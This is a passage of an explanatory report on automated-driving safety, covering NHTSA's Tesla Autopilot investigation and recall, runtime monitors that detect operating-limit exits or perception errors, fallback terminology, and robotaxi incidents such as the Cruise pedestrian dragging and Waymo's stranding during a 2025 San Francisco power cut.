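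People are also poor at supervising a system that works most of the time. The engineer Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do and many drivers stop paying attention. She added that drivers can watch the road while thinking about something else, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention.

### The Autopilot investigation

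Tesla's Autopilot leaves it to the driver to stay within its operating limits. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes Autosteer as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it works with a separate city-streets feature. Controlled-access highways have no cross traffic. According to the report, the driver is the operator of the vehicle and must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary.

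NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 of these. In the remaining 467, 14 people died and 54 were injured.

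The published figures include two totals for fatal crashes, 13 and 29. The breakdown in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains the difference:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person | 211 | 13 |
| Lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
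| Total kept | 467 | 13 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total reviewed | 956 | 29 |

The figure of 29 therefore includes crashes that investigators did not attribute to the problem under investigation. Fourteen people died in the 13 crashes they kept, and NHTSA concluded that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role in those crashes.

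The strongest evidence is how long drivers had to react. In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Across 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had still met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

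Some crashes also happened outside the limits Tesla had set. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at speed on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA found that drivers had also used Autopilot on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. The tables sort crashes by what happened, not by type of road, so they do not show how many occurred away from controlled-access highways.

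The counts also don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. That would require a reliable crash rate, and NHTSA found gaps in the data Tesla receives from its cars. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes US police record. NHTSA relied instead on the circumstances of each crash and on comparisons with other manufacturers' level 2 systems. It found that Tesla was an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few restrictions on where the system could operate. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed.

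### The recall and its aftermath

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of Tesla's Autopilot update. The update made alerts more prominent on some models and increased monitoring just after a driver engages Autopilot. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access for a week. A new option let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering would also cancel cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. Because drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway, the fifth part applied stricter attention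 requirements there when the car approached traffic lights and other traffic controls.

It did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on those roads. Yet Tesla's report describes extra checks for use "outside controlled access highways", which suggests that the car could already detect, at least much of the time, when it was on the wrong type of road. The driver still decided whether that part of the condition was met. Koopman and Widen link the recall to this lack of ODD enforcement, combined with inadequate enforcement of driver attention.

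NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough and opened a recall query, RQ24009, on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" among the problems to assess. Of the 20 crashes in updated cars that the agency knew of by then, nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the old and new software began warnings. Cars already on the road received the single-pull option turned off by default, and drivers could turn it on or off even while moving. The crashes, among more than a million updated cars, do not show that the remedy failed, because there is no matching figure for how far those cars drove on Autopilot.

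NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of those recalled, had been remedied as of 28 January 2026. That figure measures how many cars have the update, not whether the update keeps drivers attentive or within the system's limits. The recall query still appears to be open.

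## How a system can detect that it has left its limits

Without a driver to enforce its limits, a vehicle needs a runtime monitor. The monitor takes in some data x, such as a rain reading, a camera image or the internal signals of the vehicle's own software. It computes a score s(x), which should rise as the situation gets worse, and compares it with a threshold τ:

alarm if s(x) > τ, otherwise accept

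The detector usually outputs only a yes or no on whether the system has left its limits, and another part of the vehicle decides how to respond. A lower threshold catches more bad situations but causes more false alarms.

Monitors differ mainly in what their scores measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three families. ODD monitors check the operating conditions, out-of-distribution detectors check whether an input resembles the training data, and the third family tries to predict whether the model is making a mistake.

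### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor measures the attributes in the written ODD and reports whether the ODD's conditions are met. A robotaxi might compare its GPS position with the approved map area, the measured rainfall with the 10 mm/h limit, and the measured light level with the minimum for daylight driving.

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor checks six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude, each against a permitted range. For example, the distance along the approach must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the aircraft must not roll more than 10 degrees either way. If any number is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the runway software processes it.

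Engineers can read and verify these rules, which makes certification easier. They can sometimes estimate what share of out-of-scope use a rule will detect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of software approved only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany, and a location check detects 99% of that half, the check detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

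A monitor cannot detect a breach of a limit if nobody measures the relevant condition. The runway software's written ODD required clear daylight with no fog or rain, but the image data came without weather records, so the monitor could check only position and attitude. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the monitor could not detect it.

### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector learns from the training data what normal inputs look like and flags anything too different, so it doesn't need a list of conditions. The version that Dario and colleagues tested measures an image's brightness, its colour saturation, how varied its pixels are, and how many edges it contains. For each property, they worked out the range in the training images and cut off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The detector flags any image that falls outside at least one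 of these ranges.

This monitor could detect the storm, or smoke on the motorway, even if no one had anticipated either. It also produces false alarms by design. If each of the four ranges leaves out 1% of the training images and the properties are independent, the monitor would flag about 3.9% of those images (1 − 0.99⁴).

Other detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations h(x) are from their training average μ, relative to their normal variation Σ:

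s(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

If a single activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 scores 3 because it is three standard deviations above the average. Researchers usually call detectors that use this score out-of-distribution detectors too, but Dario and colleagues group them with detectors that predict errors, because an unusual activation can come from an unusual input or from a model that has processed an ordinary input incorrectly.

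### Predicting the model's own errors

When a detector misses a pedestrian, the rest of the vehicle may not register a problem. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for laser-based object detection, calls this kind of failure silent because the planning software gets no indication that an object is missing. An error-predicting monitor has to infer the mistake from indirect evidence, such as low confidence, unusual activations, disagreement between several models, or an object that flickers in and out of view.

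The runway study used a box monitor. The researchers collected activations from the model's correct detections, sorted them into groups, and recorded the minimum and maximum of each activation in each group. Each group's ranges form a box. Suppose the only box runs from 2 to 6 for the first activation and from 0 to 3 for the second. A detection with activations of 4 and 7 falls outside this box, so the monitor rejects it.

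A vision model's activations can reveal problems that are not apparent from the input image or the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid and produce a confident answer even though the model has not detected the features it normally relies on. The paper notes that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, treats the model's internal representation of the situation as a separate thing to monitor, alongside inputs and outputs.

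A monitor that predicts a model's errors is specific to that model. If developers retrain the model, its mistakes change, so they have to test the monitor again and probably refit it.

### Unusual, out of bounds or wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to distinguish three problems. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn the sign. Even with adequate data, the model may fail to learn a sign because of the training settings that developers chose.

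The table adds some invented cases to theirs. The answers are the likely ones, since each depends on the particular car and model.

| Situation | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign, European car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common sign that the model failed to learn | No | No | Yes |
| Very bright image that the model handles well | No | Yes | No |
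| Motorway-only car on a minor road that looks like a motorway | Yes | No | No |

An out-of-distribution detector can miss inputs outside the ODD if its training data includes similar ones. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 images in their training set met the runway software's ODD. A model trained on the whole set would have learned from thousands of images outside its limits, and a detector fitted to the same set would have treated those images as normal. The researchers removed the images outside the ODD before training.

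The case where a network misses a road worker because of a yellow jacket is harder to classify. If the ODD includes roadworks, an ODD monitor should not raise an alarm. A detector that measures the brightness and colour of the whole image may not respond either, because the jacket covers only a small part of it. An error-predicting monitor is more likely to catch the mistake, provided it was trained on similar ones.

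Koopman and Widen describe a different problem, involving the yellow tape that emergency services put across a road. A vehicle might correctly identify the tape as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat, but fail to recognize that it means "keep out". Robotaxis have dragged such tape down the street. A monitor that checks for misidentified objects would not detect this error. An ODD monitor could help if the ODD excludes emergency scenes, but the vehicle would need another source of information about the closure, such as a live map.

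One way to narrow the gap is to base the ODD on the model's actual performance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives a human-readable ODD from the conditions in which an object detector worked reliably in a training dataset. Leaving that ODD should then predict errors better, at least for conditions that appear in the data.

### The articulated bus

Koopman and Widen say that the robotaxi that hit an articulated bus had ignored the bus's rear half. The robotaxi's operator, Cruise, gave a more detailed and somewhat different account in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). According to Cruise, the robotaxi initially perceived both halves as the bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The rear half then hid the front half. The software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear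 would follow it, but the bus was slowing down.

The robotaxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to a Cruise statement quoted in Claims Journal (2023). Nobody was hurt (CBS News, *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus*). Cruise updated the software within two days and recalled 300 vehicles.

An ODD monitor would probably not have flagged this situation, since a bus on a city street is normal for a robotaxi. The image was not obviously unusual either. Even a monitor for missed objects might not have raised an alert, because the software had detected the bus but mispredicted its movement.

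A consistency check might have worked. The rear half of the bus was still in view, so the vehicle could have compared that half's measured position with its predicted position. If the bus was braking at 2 metres per second squared and the software expected a steady speed, the prediction would have been wrong by 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. But developers would have needed to monitor the prediction software as well as the object detector.

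### Why unfamiliarity is a poor test for errors

Guérin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the runway study, set out the difference between unfamiliar inputs and model errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), they define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect error monitor raises an alarm exactly when the model's answer f(x) to an input x differs from the correct answer Ω(x). A perfect out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when x does not come from the training distribution. It therefore rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

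It is also unclear where the training distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. None of these steps is an obvious boundary. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. They used 27 datasets and two types of neural network. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had been degraded by effects such as blur, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Even for new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed a larger share for degraded and deliberately altered images.

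The choice of test also affected which of six real monitors looked best. For example, a box monitor was clearly the most cautious when the researchers counted model errors, but not when they counted unfamiliar images. Leaving out training images that the model had misclassified improved this kind of monitor slightly, raising the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with little change in the share of alarms that were correct.

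The experiments used small, simple images, and the 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test, so it is a poor guide to the rate on a road. Whatever the rate, even a perfect out-of-distribution detector cannot catch a mistake on an input that really resembles the training data.

### How well monitors perform

Dario and colleagues compared all three families on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or located it too imprecisely. The percentages are shares of all images:

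| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error-predicting | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors. They also rejected 39% of the images the model got right. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They describe the gains as nearly additive, but the three separate gains total 12.7% and the combined gain is 9.7%, so they overlap somewhat.

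The best monitor depended on what was wrong with the image. In heavy artificial fog, the model made errors on 29.3% of images, and the out-of-distribution detector caught almost all of these errors, but it did so by rejecting 95% of all images. With medium frosted blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled from the original 20.2% to 38.6%, yet the detector rejected 19% of images, the same as without blur. The four image properties it uses evidently don't capture that kind of damage.

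The error-predicting monitor had a different weakness. With heavy noise, the model got 81.6% of images wrong, and the monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those errors. The monitor relies on the model's activations, so noise can disrupt both. The researchers suggest running the out-of-distribution detector first to remove clearly abnormal images.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to reduce this dependence by using a second model. Their monitor predicts when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, will miss a person. It compares YOLOv8's internal activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. The researchers trained a small network to turn each set of activations into a list of 64 numbers, a and b. The two lists should point in similar directions when YOLOv8 has found everyone and in different directions when it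 has missed someone. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity is low. The test used 2,693 everyday photographs of people from COCO, a standard image collection, with a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people without a monitor and 84.5% in the photographs that the monitor accepted. With three out-of-distribution detectors in place of the monitor, it found between 65.1% and 65.5%, hardly more than without a monitor. This supports the argument by Guérin and colleagues, using more realistic images.

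The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their monitor learned from examples of YOLOv8's mistakes and the out-of-distribution detectors did not. A simpler monitor that learned from the same examples but used only DINO reached 69.1%. Their monitor only rejects photographs in which YOLOv8 probably missed someone. It doesn't find the missing people, and a vehicle would still have to respond to each rejection.

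The benefit shrank in unfamiliar conditions. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual types of image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of 85% for new types of image, but its results contradict this. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 takes extra computing time, and the researchers have not yet studied the delay.

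In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored the planned path instead of the detected objects. Their monitor uses the planning system's internal signals and the predicted positions of other road users to estimate the probability that a path will lead to a collision. They tested it with four planning systems on 150 scenes from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. A plan counted as a collision if it brought the car within a metre of another road user, which happened in 7.4% to 8.1% of cases.

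When the monitor was set to catch half of these collisions, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planning system. A simple rule, which checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths of others, did better for two of the four systems. But when each method had to catch 70% of collisions, at most 19.3% of the rule's alarms were correct, compared with at least 36.8% of the monitor's. The rule relies on the planning system's own predictions, so a mistake like the one about the bus could mislead it too.

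The researchers also connected the monitor to the brakes in a simulator. In scenarios staged to be dangerous, braking after an alarm cut one system's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is the three studies' most direct evidence that a monitor can prevent harm. But such scenarios give little indication of how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

### False alarms when exits are rare

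A vehicle should spend nearly all its time inside its ODD, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem than the error rates suggest. Suppose that a robotaxi is outside its ODD for 1 minute in every 10,000. Its monitor catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. A million minutes of driving would then produce these results:

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
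| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total minutes | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if p is the share of time outside the ODD, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

P(outside | alarm) = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

The robotaxi would have a false alarm about every 100 minutes. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could have only one false alarm in about 175 hours.

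The results from Xiong and colleagues illustrate the same effect. When their monitor caught half of the collisions for one planning system, called UniAD, its false alarm rate was about 2.6% on the real recordings and 2.7% in the simulator. The share of correct alarms still differed greatly, because collisions were much more common in the simulator. The last row calculates what would happen if they were as rare as ODD exits in the example:

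| Setting | Share of plans that lead to a collision | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Staged dangerous scenarios | 50.4% | 95.0% |
| Real driving recordings | 8.1% | 63.1% |
| Invented rare case | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If errors in successive minutes were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the robotaxi's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, while the detection rate would fall only from 95% to about 90%. But low sun or a dirty lens can cause the same error repeatedly, so the improvement would probably be smaller. *TRIM* did find that using information from several moments rather than one improves the detection of missed objects. However, while the monitor waits, the vehicle keeps driving in conditions it may not be able to handle.

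The 95% detection rate is the hardest number in the example to establish. Developers can measure false alarms by driving inside the ODD, but to measure the detection rate they would need a representative sample of everything outside it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* argues that no such sample exists for advanced detectors, so tests can show which detector performs better on a given dataset but not what share of real departures it would catch. A high score on artificial fog may also apply to real fog, but it is not evidence that the detector would recognize wet concrete.

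### A name for the monitor's own failure

Overall accuracy hides these problems. The robotaxi's monitor is right in 99.0% of minutes, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99%. Standards therefore need separate terms for a missed ODD exit and a false alarm, and a way to describe an alarm that comes too late.

No existing term precisely describes a monitor's failure to detect that the system has left its limits. Under ISO 26262, the five missed minutes may not count as a malfunction if the monitor's designers specified a 95% detection rate. The terms in ISO 21448 come closer, since a missed exit could be a performance insufficiency or, if nobody specified that the monitor should detect smoke, an insufficiency of specification. But these terms also cover failures of the driving software, so a developer could record "performance insufficiency in fog" without making clear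 whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or the fog.

Machine learning terms are more precise, but they can also cause confusion. A "false negative" could mean that an object detector missed a pedestrian or that a monitor missed the detector's mistake. Dario and colleagues avoid this by using "safety gain" for the share of cases in which a monitor catches an error, "residual hazard" for the share in which it misses one, and "availability cost" for the share in which it rejects a correct result. These measurements are useful, but "residual hazard" conflicts with the standards, which define a hazard as a potential source of harm. They also measure model errors, so they would need to be adapted for ODD exits.

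Terminology for these monitors varies. *TRIM* lists introspection, self-assessment, integrity monitoring and run-time monitoring as names for the same line of research. Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean that the model is wrong, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses it to mean that the model's internal representation lacks the features it needs.

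A safety case can partly avoid the problem by stating exactly what each part of the monitor must do. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) does this for automated trucks. Its argument contains separate claims that the truck measures the ODD attributes correctly, recognises an ODD exit from those measurements, and then carries out the right manoeuvre. For the first claim, the paper suggests a safety performance indicator that tracks how often the truck fails to detect snowfall during operation. This indicator is specific enough to test, but developers would need a similar one for every other condition the truck must detect.

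## What the system does after leaving its limits

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle starts a fallback, which should end in a stable state. The robotaxi in the storm might slow down, find a place to stop, and wait with its hazard lights on until the rain eases or someone collects it. Koopman and Widen say the common approach is some form of safety shutdown. But events in San Francisco between 2023 and 2025 showed that a robotaxi can still hurt people or block their way when it stops or tries to park.

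### From the alarm to a stable state

The usual terms for this sequence come from SAE's *J3016* (2021). At automation level 3, the automated driving system (ADS) must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to intervene, while the human prepares to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to complete the fallback without help, and developers may prevent passengers from taking over to reduce the risk of a crash.

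The vehicle might continue in a reduced mode, which SAE calls "limp-home mode". For example, it could drive at 20 mph to the next exit. J3016 allows an ADS to operate outside its ODD temporarily during a fallback, as the robotaxi in the storm would have to. Developers therefore need evidence that the fallback works in conditions they ruled out for normal driving.

The vehicle can also pull over or stop in its lane. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers both manoeuvres and bases the choice between them on the state of the vehicle and the traffic. It does not cover how the vehicle detects that it needs to stop. If the ADS fails so badly that it can no longer control the vehicle, J3016 provides for a separate vehicle function that stops the vehicle in its path.

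The vehicle can also ask remote staff for help. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, but the ADS still does the driving. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle has to do something while it waits for the answer, and if it stops in a traffic lane, it holds up the traffic behind it.

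An ADS does not have to start a fallback every time it breaches its ODD. J3016 describes a vehicle that needs visible lane lines but can get past a short faded stretch by following a map or the car in front. J3016 adds in a note that a brief change in conditions is not necessarily an ODD exit, because the ADS determines when a change requires a fallback. This avoids needless stops, which matters given the false alarm rates of current monitors. But it also means a storm the ADS fails to detect might not count as an ODD exit.

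### Minimal, minimum or mitigated

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle to after a fallback. It is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes, or return to a depot.

The definition of "minimal risk condition" requires only a reduction in risk, although "minimal" suggests the lowest possible risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls the term "at best, a relative statement". The definition also covers only crash risk, so a robotaxi could meet it while blocking an ambulance.

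In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected that the definition is nearly circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state an ADS can reach, the ADS always reaches it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify as level 4, although it has long been the standard example of level 3.

Smith proposed splitting the term into the attainable condition, which is the best state that this particular ADS can reach, and the expected condition, which is the state that a working ADS should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the ADS may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The attainable condition is now a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still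 the shoulder, so the ADS has failed. Smith accepted that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

Standards bodies have gradually weakened the wording. The January 2020 definition in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but by June the definition mentioned only reducing the risk of a crash. In March 2020, UN drafters chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

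In May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of the UN text. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the amendment, *ADS*, gives no reason. A likely reason is that "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's new mandatory standard keeps "minimum risk condition".

"Mitigated" is more accurate, but it does not solve Smith's problem, because almost any stop mitigates some risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft UN guidance under which the vehicle should stop fully and have its parking brake on. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

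### The Cruise pedestrian dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her.

Cruise later hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Koopman combined their reports into a timeline:

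| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs her over |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
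| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the vehicle into a degraded mode, which slows it to a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi stopped early because it detected that it was not moving normally. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. It never recognised that someone was underneath, even though a side camera showed her legs throughout.

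After its first stop, the vehicle moved again in an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Exponent found three errors behind this movement, as summarised by Carrier Management (2024): the vehicle failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had its own location wrong. It classified the crash as a side impact, and clearing the lane might have been reasonable after a minor one.

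This crash is therefore evidence for stopping and against moving again too soon. The first stop left the woman under the car, but the pullover made her injuries much worse. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the vehicle should have waited for remote staff, who connected about three seconds after the first stop. The staff would have needed longer to understand what had happened, but the emergency responders who arrived eight minutes after the crash wanted the car to stay where it was.

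Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. If so, the attempt to avoid blocking traffic helped cause the dragging, which was a worse problem. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

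### Interference with the fire department

By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work. The fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen say that such interference often involves a vehicle that stops and stays put to avoid a crash in a situation it cannot handle. The stop may prevent a crash, but it can also delay a fire engine behind the vehicle.

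No incident was definitively shown to have harmed a person through interference, but firefighters who have to deal with a robotaxi have less attention for the emergency. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. In one of the eleven, a robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine that was crossing on red with its lights and siren on, injuring a passenger in the robotaxi.

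The reports show a weakness in judging each stop only by the risk that the vehicle will hit something. A stop that may cause no trouble on an empty street at night could delay a rescue outside a burning building. The reports cover more than failed fallbacks, however, and they don't show how often robotaxis interfere with emergency crews, which would require knowing how often they met crews without trouble.

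### Fleets that stop together

In August 2023, a long line of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. Koopman and Widen report that the stranding was attributed to a concert elsewhere that overloaded the mobile phone network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or other disaster cut communications or the power to traffic signals.

A power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that mobile networks also failed and that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his home and that his Uber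 driver had to swerve through them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's vehicles responded to a power cut. The vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed vehicles added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

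A small calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has N cars, the staff can answer s requests a minute, and each car drives for T minutes between requests. If every car stops while it waits, the number waiting settles at about

waiting = N − sT, or close to zero if sT is greater than N

If each car asks for help six times as often as usual, most of a fleet could be immobilised. For example, staff who can answer 20 requests a minute can easily keep up with 1,000 cars that each ask for help every 120 minutes. If a power cut makes each car ask every 20 minutes, about 600 cars end up waiting, for around half an hour each. These numbers are invented, apart from the fleet size, because Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the number of staff and the waiting times.

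Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic signals, but its remote staff ran short of capacity. ODDs usually cover road and weather conditions, not staff capacity. A car that depends on quick answers from them arguably needs a limit on response time in its ODD and a fallback for when nobody replies.

Before Waymo explained the event, Smith listed several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Communications might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion from the staff, or the system for sorting requests might have been inadequate. Waymo's explanation is closest to the last. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

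Waymo said it would give its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for help in the next power cut. It would help less after an earthquake that also damaged the roads, because many cars would need help for other reasons at the same time.

### What the existing terms would have recorded

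The table applies the current definitions to the three cases.

| Term | Pedestrian dragging | Fire department interference | Mass strandings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (ISO 26262) | Recorded | Missed unless someone was injured | Missed unless someone was injured |
| Malfunctioning behaviour (ISO 26262) | Probably missed | Missed if the car stopped as designed | Missed if the cars waited as designed |
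| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Recorded | Recorded only if developers consider the effects of delay | Recorded only if developers consider the effects of delay |
| Loss (UL 4600) | Recorded | Missed without injury or damage | Missed without injury or damage |
| ODD exit | Missed | Depends on whether the ODD excludes emergency scenes | Missed if the ODD includes dark signals and omits response times |
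| Minimal risk condition (J3016) | Missed | Missed if the car reached a stable stop | Missed if the cars reached a stable stop |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi, so its dragging of the pedestrian fits ISO 21448 much better than ISO 26262. A broad reading of "malfunctioning behaviour" could still bring it under ISO 26262, as it could for the car that drives under a lorry.

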